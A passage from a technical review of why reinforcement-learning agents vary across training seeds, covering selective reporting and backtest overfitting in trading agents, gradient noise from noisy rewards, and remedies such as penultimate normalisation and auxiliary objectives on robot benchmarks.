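| AlphaGen | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| AlphaQCM | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

AlphaSAGE's main result is about 1.5 standard deviations above its five-seed mean, while the main results for all three competing methods are below their own means. Either luck or selection could produce this pattern. Comparing means instead of main results shrinks AlphaSAGE's lead over AlphaForge from 0.83 to 0.54, but the lead is still far larger than the spread between seeds would explain.

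AlphaSAGE's lead over genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and recombination, is less secure. Genetic programming scored 1.55 in the main table, slightly more than AlphaSAGE's five-seed mean, but the seed test did not include it. The seed table may also contain an error, because all seven of AlphaSAGE's averages are identical to the results the paper lists elsewhere for a version with a three-layer encoder.

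Selection has the same effect when researchers compare settings instead of seeds. Lin and colleagues varied eight settings one at a time, with five seeds for each variant. The best variant, which tripled the learning rate, beat the original settings by 13.4 points on the validation years. But when they reran the original settings with five more seeds, the result was 8.2 points higher than with the first set of seeds. Much of the best variant's apparent advantage could therefore have been luck.

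To check, they trained 100 new agents with the higher learning rate. The improvement on validation was real but smaller, with a median excess return of 13.3% compared with 6.0% for the original settings (p = 0.0008). On the test window, 35 of the new agents beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 of the original ones (p = 0.36). The 95% interval for the change in success rate is about −7 to +19 percentage points, so the test doesn't confirm a benefit, but a useful one is still possible.

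Someone deploying a single agent has good reason to pick the one with the best validation score, but the benefit depends on how well validation scores predict later results. For the original 100 agents, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.25. If the relationship is roughly linear, the best of ten agents on validation should score only about 0.4 SD above average on the test, compared with 1.5 SD if the correlation were perfect. With the higher learning rate, the correlation was 0.02, so picking the agent with the best validation score would have given almost no benefit.

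### Backtest overfitting

Finance researchers have studied the same selection problem in trading strategies, where they call it backtest overfitting. A backtest simulates how a strategy would have done on past prices. If someone tries many strategies and keeps the one with the best backtest, the result may reflect luck in that period.

Bailey and colleagues calculated how easily it happens. Suppose N independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and someone tests them on one year of data. The expected Sharpe ratio of the best is approximately

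0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve, and e is about 2.718. Ten strategies give a best Sharpe ratio of 1.57 by this approximation. (The exact value is 1.54, as in the table above.)

For y years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio among worthless strategies is divided by √y, so a longer backtest offers some protection against picking a lucky one. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, trying more than 45 independent strategies makes it likely that a worthless one will reach a Sharpe ratio of 1. Over 345 trading days, the length of Lin and colleagues' window, five strategies are enough. Over 91 days, the best of three worthless strategies would be expected to reach 1.4, slightly more than the best of AlphaGen's three seeds.

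Keeping a test window out of training doesn't solve the problem if researchers report the best of several runs on it, because each run is another chance of a lucky result. Runs of one configuration are usually not fully independent, however, so ten seeds may offer fewer such chances than ten unrelated strategies.

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a version of the Sharpe ratio that corrects for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Without the second correction, the deflated ratio works as follows.

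1. Calculate the SD of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials.
2. Multiply it by the expected maximum from the formula above. This gives the Sharpe ratio that the best trial would reach by luck if none had any skill.
3. Subtract this threshold from the best observed Sharpe ratio and divide by the standard error of that ratio.
4. Convert the result into a probability with the normal curve.

Suppose ten runs have Sharpe ratios with an SD of 0.5 on three years of data, and the best ratio is 1.2. The standard error of that ratio is 1/√3, or 0.58. If the best run were the only one, its ratio would be 2.1 standard errors above zero, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. With ten runs, the luck threshold is 0.5 × 1.57 = 0.79. The best ratio is only 0.7 standard errors above that threshold, so the probability drops to 76%, below the usual 95%.

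This calculation uses the spread between runs. With an SD of 0.13, the threshold for ten runs would be 0.2, but with AlphaGen's SD of 2.2 it would be 3.5. A researcher therefore needs to keep the results of failed runs to apply the correction properly.

Another method, from *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017), estimates how often selection fails. It divides the history into blocks and tries every way of assigning half of them to selection and half to testing. For each split, it picks the strategy that did best on the selection half and ranks it against the others on the testing half. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median in testing. If the candidates are runs of one configuration, a value near 50% means that choosing the best run is no better than choosing at random.

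*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) applies this idea to agents trained with algorithms such as PPO and SAC. It estimates each agent's probability of overfitting and rejects the agent if the estimate reaches a chosen limit. This is meant to catch researchers who go back and forth between training and test data, and agents whose good results depend on a lucky choice of settings.

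These corrections are most useful for someone who must choose one strategy from many, since strategies may differ in quality for a reason. Seeds are arbitrary numbers, so for a claim about a training method, it is simpler to report every run.

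## Why would market noise widen the spread?

Daily stock returns are mostly noise, so trading agents might vary more from run to run than agents that play games. There are four plausible reasons: noisy rewards make training updates less accurate, a weak signal makes good and bad policies hard to tell apart, trading magnifies small differences between agents, and markets change after training ends. Experiments on games and language models partly support the first reason. The support for the other three is mainly arithmetic and indirect evidence, because the trading studies described above did not isolate any single cause.

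Market noise also can't be the whole explanation. Tanaka and Mahmood found wide spreads in simulated robots, with no market involved.

### Noisy rewards make noisy updates

PPO and similar algorithms improve a policy by estimating its policy gradient, the change in the network's weights that would raise the expected return fastest. They estimate it from the episodes the agent happens to play. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, an update makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's return. An action followed by a lucky price rise therefore gets the same credit as a good decision that led to the same return.

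Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, measure how unreliable the estimate is with a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = variance of the estimated gradient ÷ squared length of the true gradient

At a ratio of 1, the typical error is as large as the gradient itself. Averaging N independent episodes divides the ratio by N.

The ratio could be very large in a market. Suppose an agent picks one of two stocks each day with equal probability, and its only weight is the log-odds of picking the better one. The better stock earns an average of 2 basis points (0.02 percentage points) more per day. Each stock's daily return also has independent noise with an SD of 100 basis points. The true gradient is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, while an estimate from one day has an SD of about 0.5 × 100 = 50. The ratio is (50 ÷ 0.5)² = 10,000.

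One pass over the 1,468 trading days in Lin and colleagues' training history lowers the ratio to 6.8. The typical error is still 2.6 times the gradient, and the estimate points in the wrong direction about 35% of the time.

Han and Yang calculated the ratio exactly for simple control systems. It usually rose as the policy improved, because the true gradient shrinks near the best policy and the policy explores less. In a one-step task with little exploration, the ratio grows in proportion to σ₀²/σ², where σ₀ is the SD of the starting states and σ is the SD of the exploratory actions, so halving σ quadruples the ratio.

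Noisy updates can also ruin a training run. In a test on one system, a policy near the optimum collapsed after a single inaccurate update. Larger batches of experience delayed the collapse, and using the exact gradient prevented it.

The noise in these experiments came from exploration and starting states, not from rewards. Reward noise that doesn't depend on the agent's actions should also raise the ratio, because it adds variance without changing the true gradient. Han and Yang did not test this, and they leave open exactly how the ratio relates to instability.

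Subtracting a prediction of the return can remove some of the noise. Lin and colleagues' reward subtracts the average return of all 103 stocks, which removes market-wide movements but leaves each stock's own unpredictable movements.

### Noise in the critic's updates

PPO's critic learns from the same noisy returns. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) derives how the noise affects the critic's updates. Let V be the critic's prediction for a state, R a sampled return from that state and μ the true average return. The critic's last layer computes V = W·h, where h is a list of features from the rest of the network and W is a list of weights.

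1. The critic's loss is ½(V − R)², so the gradient with respect to W is (V − R)h.
2. The squared length of this gradient is (V − R)²‖h‖².
3. Write V − R as (V − μ) + (μ − R) and square it. The cross term, 2(V − μ)(μ − R), averages to zero because R averages to μ.
4. The average squared gradient is therefore

‖h‖² × [(V − μ)² + Var(R)]

The first term in the brackets is the squared prediction error, and the second is the variance of the return. Training can reduce only the first. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 and the critic's error falls from 10 to 1. The sum in the brackets falls from 200 to 101, and the share due to noise rises from 50% to 99%, so a nearly perfect critic still receives large updates that are almost entirely noise.

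Zhou and colleagues checked this prediction on a language model trained to solve programming problems with graded scores. They examined 512 answers at each of three points in training. Problems with more variable scores tended to produce larger critic gradients, and the pattern was stronger at the later points. Dividing each problem's loss by the standard deviation of its scores largely removed the pattern.

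They then trained the model three times with their full method and three times with the strongest alternative. Two of the runs with the alternative collapsed, and none with the full method did. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.4 by Fisher's exact test), and the full method also split the critic's data into smaller batches. Training was more stable with division by the SD in a separate comparison that changed nothing else.

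The same problem could arise in trading because some periods are much more volatile than others. If the SD of returns triples in a crisis, the noise term becomes nine times as large, so a few turbulent weeks could dominate the critic's learning. Nobody has shown that this makes trading agents less consistent, and a result from Lin and colleagues suggests that the critic is not the only problem. When they trained the critic before training five imitation agents with PPO, the agents still lost the strategy they had copied. This is weak evidence, because the critic's error fell by only 18–36% in four runs and rose in the fifth.

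### Experiments with added reward noise

Finance researchers often assume that market noise makes results inconsistent. *Leveraging Deep Learning and Online Source Sentiment for Financial Portfolio Management* (Nousi, Avramelou et al., 2023) warns that unstable training can give trading agents vastly different backtest results, and recommends calculating rewards from the average of the next ten prices to filter out noise. The argument is plausible, but a proper test would vary the amount of noise and measure the spread across seeds.

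Suzuki and Ogata (2021) came closest to such a test in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*. They trained an actor-critic agent on the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pong, adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 to the rewards. They trained it five times at each noise level, with different initial weights, and reported that results varied more as the noise increased. Their plots show this as the range from the worst run to the best. That range depends only on the two most extreme of the five runs, so the experiment supports the expected direction of the effect but does not reliably measure its size.

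Tools for a larger test already exist. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how to disturb a task's rewards by adding Gaussian or uniform noise, or by multiplying each reward by a random factor. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides small artificial tasks in which a researcher can adjust the noise in rewards and in state changes separately. A complete DQN run on these tasks takes about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so training 100 seeds at each of ten noise levels would take about ten hours.

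More noise would not necessarily widen the spread. Very heavy noise could make every run fail, leaving their scores close together, and moderate noise can help agents explore. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to rewards and gradually reduced it to zero during training. On a robot task that gave a reward only when a block reached its target, PPO and SAC both scored 0 without the noise, and about 40 and 76 with it.

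Ma and colleagues prove that noisy rewards make a network's outputs vary more from one input to another. Variation between runs is a different quantity, but part of their proof applies to it too. A training step with noisy targets equals the noise-free step plus a random term that averages to zero, so two identical networks that receive different noise will have different weights after a single step. This does not imply that their final scores will differ more, since noise that rescues failing runs could narrow the spread. The paper's results compare average scores from five seeds and don't show whether noise widens the spread.

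Two other projects used too few seeds to answer the question. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests agents at five levels of reward noise, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 10, but uses only four seeds per level. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests agents with noisy rewards and compares their average scores over three seeds.

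### A weak signal makes policies hard to tell apart

Even if every update were accurate, the training data might not show which policy is best. Suppose a policy earns 2 basis points a day more than the market on average, and the daily difference has an SD of 100. Over 1,468 days, the standard error of the average is

100 ÷ √1,468 = 2.6 basis points

The policy's edge over the market is 0.77 standard errors above zero, so through bad luck alone the policy would trail the market over the training period 22% of the time. The edge would reach two standard errors only with 10,000 trading days of data, or about 40 years.

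Policies that look almost equal in training can still end far apart on the test window. If two policies are equally good but the difference between their daily returns has an SD of 100 basis points, the gap between them after 345 days has an SD of 100 × √345 = 1,860 basis points, or about 19 percentage points before compounding.

Similar trading strategies can produce very different returns. On the test window, Lin and colleagues' momentum rule beat buy-and-hold by 424 percentage points when it held the 15 stocks with the highest returns over the previous 20 days, but by only 7 points when it used the previous 120 days. These rules involve no training, so seeds did not cause the gap, but a trained agent could easily end up closer to one rule than the other.

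The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't fully explain the PPO agents' results. If a weak signal were the only problem, the agents should still have done well on their training data. The median agent gained 116% over the training years, compared with a median of 377% for 20,000 portfolios simulated by Lin and colleagues, each of which bought 15 random stocks and held them without trading. PPO therefore failed to find policies that were clearly better on the training data, so poor optimisation must also have contributed.

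### Every run sees the same price history

A weak signal can widen the spread only after initial weights, exploratory actions or other random choices have made the runs differ. All 100 agents trained on the same prices, so a stock that rose by luck in 2019 rose for every one of them. If training always found the single best policy for that history, every run would learn the same lucky patterns and the spread would be zero. But when many policies score almost equally well, the data does little to bring runs that have diverged back to the same policy.

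In the two-stock example, half of the variance in the gradient estimate comes from which stock the agent happened to pick each day. These picks differ between runs, and repeated passes over the history average out their effect. The other half comes from the prices themselves, which are the same for every run, and further training on those prices doesn't remove it. With unlimited passes, the noise-to-signal ratio would fall from 6.8 only to 3.4, and every run would have the same estimate, which could still be wrong.

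The experiments on games provide only limited evidence about markets. When a program adds fresh random noise to each reward, every run gets different noise. Trading agents that learn from one price history share much of the same noise, so the same amount of it may make their results differ less. A closer test would assign a fixed noise value to each date, reuse those values in every run and change only the seed. Repeating this with stronger and weaker noise would show how much market noise contributes to the spread.

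### Trading magnifies small differences

Compounding widens the gap between agents' returns over time. If one agent earns 10 basis points a day more than another, it has 41% more money after 345 days. In a flat market where the weaker agent breaks even, their returns differ by 41 percentage points. If the weaker agent gained 240%, as buy-and-hold did in Lin and colleagues' test window, the difference would be about 140 points.

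Leverage, or investing borrowed money, widens the gaps further. An agent that invests twice its capital roughly doubles its daily gains and losses, so differences in financial return also roughly double. The Sharpe ratio changes much less, because its numerator and denominator both double. Leverage can't explain the spread among Lin and colleagues' agents, which traded without borrowing.

Choosing a fixed number of stocks can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in returns. Suppose two agents each hold 15 stocks in equal amounts and disagree only about the 15th, because their scores for two stocks are almost tied. The 15th stock makes up 6.7% of each portfolio. If one of the two stocks triples in price and the other stays flat, the agents' returns differ by 13 percentage points. Had the agents invested in proportion to their scores, each would have held almost equal amounts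 of both stocks. Lin and colleagues use this effect to explain the differences between runs with the same seed, but the explanation is untested.

Small changes in an agent's outputs can sharply reduce its returns. In one test, eight imitation agents traded over the training years with and without PPO's exploration noise, and their networks were not updated. On average, the agents held nearly the same stocks either way, and their overlap with the momentum rule fell only from 13.7 to 13.2 of 15 stocks. But daily turnover (purchases plus sales, as a share of the portfolio) rose from 21.5% to 49.9% with the noise, and the median training score fell from +0.89 to −8.59. Final wealth was about 47% lower than without the noise.

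Trading costs explain nearly all of the 9.5 fall in the score. At 0.15% of every purchase and sale, the extra turnover over 1,447 days would lower it by about 9.2. The noise probably moved stocks in and out of the top 15 from day to day, though Lin and colleagues did not measure this directly. The experiment shows that trading can make small changes expensive, but not how much costs widen the spread between finished agents, which normally trade without exploration noise.

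### Markets change after training

Training data can't show which of two policies is better if they behave differently only in conditions the data doesn't contain. Two runs may perform equally well in a calm, rising market and respond very differently to a crash. Even in familiar conditions, a strategy that used to lose money may become profitable.

Over the training years, the momentum rule gained 299% after costs, 50 percentage points less than holding all 103 stocks in equal amounts. On the test window, it beat buy-and-hold by 68 points. An agent that happened to lean towards momentum would therefore have looked worse than other agents in training and then done better than most of them on the test window.

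The rule's advantage also varied between test periods. The table gives results in percentage points relative to buy-and-hold, with the PPO agents scored on their final weights.

| Period | Buy-and-hold return | Momentum rule | Median PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −13.0% | −11.3 | −3.9 |
| 2023 | +56.4% | +52.1 | −20.6 |
| 2024 | +32.9% | +24.0 | −27.1 |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | +240.1% | +68.3 | −96.3 |

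The median PPO agent did better than the momentum rule in the falling market of 2022 and worse in the three rising markets. The ranking of individual agents may also change between validation and test. Among the first six imitation agents, the one with the best validation score had the worst test result, and the one with the worst validation score had the best. The rank correlation was −0.77, although with only six agents this could be chance (p = 0.07).

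These results show that market changes can change how strategies rank, but not that these changes widen the spread between seeds. Testing that would require comparing the same agents in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, over periods of equal length and similar volatility.

### More seeds don't replace more market data

A test window is a single sample of market history, so a trading score would be uncertain even if every run produced the same agent. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, gives the standard error of a Sharpe ratio. For independent, normally distributed returns, it is approximately

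√((1 + S²/2) ÷ T)

Here S is the Sharpe ratio per period and T is the number of periods. An agent with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1 after one year of 252 trading days has a daily ratio of 1 ÷ √252 = 0.063, with a standard error of about 0.063. Multiplying by √252 gives an annualised standard error of 1.0. The 95% interval for the true Sharpe ratio therefore runs from about −1 to 3, so the strategy could be a losing one or an outstanding one. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 16 years of data.

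Testing more seeds on the same year helps very little, because the runs share much of their luck. If each run's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of σ, and the runs' daily returns have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over K runs is approximately

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ K]

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the standard error of the average is 0.92 with five runs and 0.90 with 100, and it cannot fall below 0.89.

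Lin and colleagues measured how well each PPO agent's daily ranking of the stocks matched that day's returns. The rank correlation averaged +0.0043 and was positive for 66 of the 100 agents. They reject as invalid the seemingly strong p-value of 0.00018 that comes from treating the agents as independent. All the agents faced the same 345 days and tended to be right or wrong together. With 103 stocks, chance alone gives one day's correlation an SD of about 0.10, so the standard error over 345 days is about 0.0054, which is larger than the measured average.

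Running more seeds is still the right way to measure how much runs differ on a given window. It also helps when comparing two training methods on that window, because luck that affects both equally cancels out. But it can't show whether the average score or the spread would be similar in another year. In the example with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, going from five seeds to 100 lowers the standard error from 0.92 to 0.90, while testing the original five on a second year of data lowers it to 0.65.

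## What reduces the spread on standard benchmarks?

Small changes to an agent's networks can narrow the spread, mostly by stopping runs from failing early in training. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, more than halved the average SD on five simulated robot tasks by normalising one layer of the network that chooses actions. The benefit depends on the algorithm. When Tanaka and Mahmood tested similar changes in 2026, the spread narrowed in PPO but not in SAC. The evidence for auxiliary objectives is weaker. One made no clear difference when used alone early in training, but seemed to help on tasks with rare rewards after researchers had fixed other problems.

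### Runs that never learn

Bjorck and colleagues studied DrQ-v2, then one of the best agents at controlling simulated robots from images. It builds on DDPG, which adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. They chose the five of 21 tasks whose published results varied most relative to the mean, then trained 40 new runs on each. Scores range from 0 to 1,000.

On one task, teaching a simulated walker to walk, the mean score was 769, with a standard deviation of 350. Most runs learned to walk and ended with similar scores. Several had not improved halfway through training, and most of those never did. The mean and standard deviation imply that roughly a fifth of the runs failed. Without the failed runs, the spread would have been small.

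Bjorck and colleagues tested whether unlucky starting points cause some runs to do badly. For each task, they created ten starting points, each with its own initial weights and batch of random experience. They trained two runs from each starting point and let all later randomness differ. If some starting points were bad, both runs from them should have tended to do badly, but the correlation between paired runs was close to zero. Ten pairs per task are too few to rule out a modest effect, since the 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends to about ±0.6 for a single task and about ±0.3 for the average of five tasks.

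This result is compatible with the DQN experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, in which performance varied widely between runs that differed only in their initial weights. A change in initial weights is enough to make runs diverge, even though a given set of weights can lead to success in one run and failure in another.

Three other explanations also failed.

- **Oversensitive tasks.** When the researchers replaced a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones, its score declined gradually. The tasks don't demand one exact sequence of actions.
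- **Noisy testing.** Each test covered ten episodes, and the resulting noise was small compared with the differences between runs.
- **Poor image features.** Some runs started with image-processing layers copied from a successful run. The average SD over the five tasks was 174 or 188, depending on the learning rate for those layers, compared with 181 for the original agent.

### Saturated outputs

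The failed runs shared a symptom in the actor's last step. A robot's motors have limits, so DrQ-v2 uses the function tanh(x) to squeeze each raw output x into the range from −1 to 1. The function's slope, 1 − tanh²(x), shrinks quickly as x moves away from 0.

| Raw output x | Action tanh(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |

The actor's update is the product of three factors: how the critic's estimate changes with the action, how the action changes with x, and how x changes with the weights. At x = 5, the second factor is 0.0002, so the update almost vanishes even if a different action would be much better. Engineers call such an output saturated.

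In the walking task, all the runs seemed to start saturated, with actions close to −1 or 1 and tiny gradients. Most escaped and then improved steadily, while the failed runs stayed saturated throughout training. Even the failed runs collected some reward from the beginning, so a lack of reward was not the cause. They also kept exploring, because DrQ-v2 adds its exploration noise after the tanh step.

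These observations show that saturation accompanied failure but not that it caused it. Stronger evidence comes from changes that keep the raw outputs small.

### Keeping the outputs small

The most effective change was penultimate normalisation, which rescales the last hidden layer before the network computes its output. If h is the list of features in that layer and W contains the output weights, the raw output becomes

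x = W(h ÷ ‖h‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose h contains two features, 30 and 40, and both output weights are 0.1. Without normalisation, x = 7 and the slope of tanh is about 0.000003. The length of h is 50, so normalisation turns the features into 0.6 and 0.8. Then x = 0.14 and the slope is 0.98. With normalisation, x can't exceed the length of the weight vector, however large the features become.

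Bjorck and colleagues compared this with several alternatives.

- An output penalty adds λ‖x‖² to the loss, with λ set to only 0.000001. Such a small value can work because the optimiser, Adam, rescales its updates. When saturation has reduced the rest of the gradient to almost nothing, the penalty dominates.
- Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's features and divides by their standard deviation.
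- Output normalisation limits the size of x directly.
- Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input.
- Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, here 1 or 10.
- Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from zero, here over the first 10,000 steps.
- Small final weights start the last layer of both networks at a hundredth of its usual size.

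They trained ten runs of each variant on each task and compared them with the original 40 runs. The last column below averages the SDs of the four tasks other than walking.

| Change | Mean score | Average SD | SD, walking | SD, other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 404.8 | 181.0 | 350 | 139 |
| Normalised actor | 477.9 | 84.1 | 8 | 103 |
| Normalised actor and critic | 568.2 | 92.3 | 7 | 114 |
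| Output penalty | 468.4 | 100.3 | 15 | 122 |
| Output normalisation | 437.6 | 85.2 | 17 | 102 |
| Layer normalisation | 507.1 | 141.7 | 14 | 174 |
| Spectral normalisation | 279.1 | 105.2 | 128 | 100 |
| Warm-up | 384.1 | 168.5 | 423 | 105 |
| Gradient clipping at 1 | 350.7 | 187.5 | 425 | 128 |
| Gradient clipping at 10 | 326.0 | 196.6 | 426 | 139 |
| Small final weights | 278.5 | 199.3 | 444 | 138 |

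On the walking task, five changes eliminated the failures: the two versions of penultimate normalisation, layer normalisation, output normalisation and the output penalty. If a fifth of runs normally fail, ten runs would all succeed by luck about 11% of the time, so any one of these results could be chance, but it is very unlikely that all five are. All five changes limit how large the outputs or the features behind them can get, which supports the saturation explanation. Clipping and warm-up, which limit the updates, did not help. Starting with small weights in the final layer did not help either, which suggests that the outputs become too large during training rather than starting that way.

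The walking task accounts for about 70% of the normalised actor's improvement in average SD. On the other four tasks, the average SD fell by about a quarter, from 139 to 103, though the SD did not fall on one of them, turning an object with a finger. With layer normalisation, the average SD of the other four tasks rose, so the whole reduction came from the walking task.

Normalising the critic as well raised the mean from 478 to 568 but left the SD about the same. In a separate test on a reaching task, the critic's estimates fluctuated widely early in training without normalisation but grew smoothly with it. Bjorck and colleagues think steadier estimates give the actor a clearer signal to learn from.

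### A narrow spread with poor scores

Spectral normalisation had nearly the same average SD as the output penalty (105 compared with 100), but a lower mean score (279 compared with 468). In the finger task, it cut the SD from 221 to 61, but the mean also fell from 279 to 101. Its runs were more alike largely because fewer of them did well. Output normalisation had the same effect on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, where the SD fell from 76 to 17 and the mean from 122 to 13.

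Judged by SD alone, an agent that fails in every run can look slightly better than one that learns. When Bjorck and colleagues increased the learning rate tenfold on the walking task, the original agent's SD fell from 350 to 4 because none of its runs learned to walk, and its mean was 27. At the same learning rate, an agent with several of the remedies combined had an SD of 6 and a mean of 955.

### How auxiliary objectives shape a network

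An auxiliary objective trains the network to predict or control something besides its main task. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) presents an influential example, UNREAL, an agent built for three-dimensional mazes and Atari games. Its policy, critic and three extra training tasks share layers that process the image and retain information about recent events.

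- In pixel control, the agent learns which actions would most change the picture in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid.
- In reward prediction, it looks at three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples contain a reward, however rare rewards are in the game.
- In value replay, it trains the critic again on stored experience.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

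L = L(main) + λ₁L(value replay) + λ₂L(pixel control) + λ₃L(reward prediction)

Each update to the shared layers uses a weighted sum of the gradients from all the losses. The pixel-control and reward-prediction outputs influence the agent's behaviour only by changing the features available to the policy and critic.

Across 13 levels of the maze environment, UNREAL's average score was 87% of an expert human's, compared with 54% for the same agent without the extra tasks. Those averages cover only the best three training jobs, so they leave out any failures among the rest. Jaderberg and colleagues also report that UNREAL is more robust to the choice of learning rate and exploration bonus. Their jobs differed in both these settings and their seeds, so the results don't measure the spread across seeds for a single configuration.

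Training the network to reconstruct the image sped up early learning but lowered the final score below that of the plain agent. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction focused the network on irrelevant parts of the image, because objects that gave rewards were rarely visible.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, offer a theory of why auxiliary objectives might rescue a run that would otherwise get stuck. They write a value estimate as a weighted sum of features:

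V = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + φ₃w₃ + …

1. The update to each feature φᵢ is proportional to the prediction error times the weight wᵢ.
2. If the agent has not yet found any reward, zero is the correct prediction everywhere.
3. Training can reach that prediction by shrinking all the weights towards zero.
4. With the weights near zero, the features hardly change any more, even if a reward finally appears.

An auxiliary objective has its own weights and targets, so it can keep the features changing, but whether it does depends on the targets. Lyle and Rowland analysed an idealised agent with a very large number of extra predictions and fixed output weights. The features still shrank towards zero when every prediction concerned the same absent reward, but not when the agent predicted the values of randomly generated rewards.

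Adding invented rewards to a version of DQN led to strong performance on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, but the agent was unstable on Seaquest. The theory describes how one network's features evolve. It suggests that invented rewards will leave fewer runs stuck when the game's own rewards are rare, but it does not predict the spread between runs.

### Do auxiliary objectives narrow the spread?

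Bjorck and colleagues tested an auxiliary self-supervised objective, in which the network learns, without using rewards, to predict the features of one video frame from those of the adjacent frame. They applied it only at the beginning of training and ran each task ten times.

| Self-supervised learning | Mean score | Average SD | SD, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 404.8 | 181.0 | 350 |
| First 10,000 steps | 424.6 | 219.5 | 426 |
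| First 20,000 steps | 425.5 | 174.1 | 374 |

The differences in SD are small enough to be due to chance, and with so few runs, a real change of a quarter in either direction could easily go unnoticed. Still, the result fits the saturation explanation, because the extra objective trained the image-processing layers and part of the critic, while the failed runs were stuck at the actor's output.

The researchers then built an agent that combined a normalised actor and critic, the output penalty and 10,000 steps of self-supervised learning. Over 40 runs per task, its mean score was 594.0 and its average SD was 81.8. On the walking task, the SD was only 6. If a fifth of runs on that task still failed, all 40 would succeed only about once in 7,500 attempts, so the remedies clearly worked. But normalising both networks had by itself reduced the average SD to 92.3, and the combined agent was not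 tested without self-supervised learning, so the comparison can't show whether that component contributed anything.

Across all 21 tasks, the combined agent's average standard deviation was less than half the original agent's. It scored lower than the original on two tasks, running as a cheetah and walking on four legs, but a higher learning rate improved those scores.

Most of the remaining spread came from tasks with rare rewards. On four of these tasks, Bjorck and colleagues tried three further changes to the combined agent, including using self-supervised learning throughout training and delaying training until the agent had found its first reward.

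The third changed how the agent combined its two critics. Like SAC, DrQ-v2 uses the lower of their two estimates. When rewards are rare, one critic may predict zero almost everywhere. The lower estimate is then also zero, and because the critics train on targets computed from it, both can get stuck at zero. The researchers' change, which they call asymmetric clipping, uses the average of the two estimates to train the critics but still uses the lower one to train the actor.

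They tested all eight combinations of the three changes with ten runs per task. Each entry below gives the mean score and the average SD over the four tasks.

| Other changes | Self-supervised for 10,000 steps | Self-supervised throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 690, SD 248 | 595, SD 237 |
| Delayed training | 705, SD 207 | 737, SD 142 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 788, SD 143 | 837, SD 59 |
| Both | 704, SD 217 | 788, SD 137 |

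Extending self-supervised learning on its own hardly changed the average SD but lowered the mean. On a task where a cart must swing up and balance a pole, the mean fell from 642 to 235. Combining the extension with asymmetric clipping gave the best result in the experiment, an SD of 59. Bjorck and colleagues suggest that poor features may become the limiting factor only after the other problems are fixed.

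Each row compares the same agent with less and more of the auxiliary objective, so this design isolates the objective's effect, unlike the test of the combined agent. The SD is lower with more of the objective in all four rows. The average SD falls by about 30%, from 204 to 144, while the average score rises slightly. This is the study's best evidence that an auxiliary objective can make runs more consistent.

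This evidence is fragile because one task, swinging up a pendulum, accounts for about two thirds of the reduction, and its SD depends on a few failed runs. With asymmetric clipping and extended self-supervised learning, the pendulum's SD was 24. Adding delayed training, which had little effect on average, raised it back to 221. A single failure among the ten runs could cause most of that increase, so the best combination's low SD of 59 is probably partly luck. But in a later test with new seeds on all 21 tasks, an agent with both changes had less than a third of the original agent's average SD.

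*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) used an evolutionary search to find an auxiliary objective that raised scores, then trained SAC with and without it, using ten seeds per task. On 12 tasks in which the agent received numbers such as joint positions instead of images, the SD after 100,000 steps was higher with the objective on nine and lower on three. That split could be due to chance (p = 0.15 by a sign test), but it doesn't suggest that the objective generally reduces the spread.

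An auxiliary objective that helps failing runs succeed can widen the spread before narrowing it, and two of the tasks show both effects. On a task where a walker only has to stand, the mean rose from 862 to 935 and the SD fell from 196 to 32, as one would expect if the objective prevented failures. On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand, plain SAC had a mean of 26 and an SD of 40. Adding the objective raised the mean to 177 and the SD to 257, apparently because some runs had begun to succeed while others had not.

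When the input was images, the SD after 500,000 steps was lower with the objective on five of six tasks. But plain SAC never averaged more than 344 out of 1,000 on them, so the comparison is mostly between an agent that learned the tasks and one that didn't.

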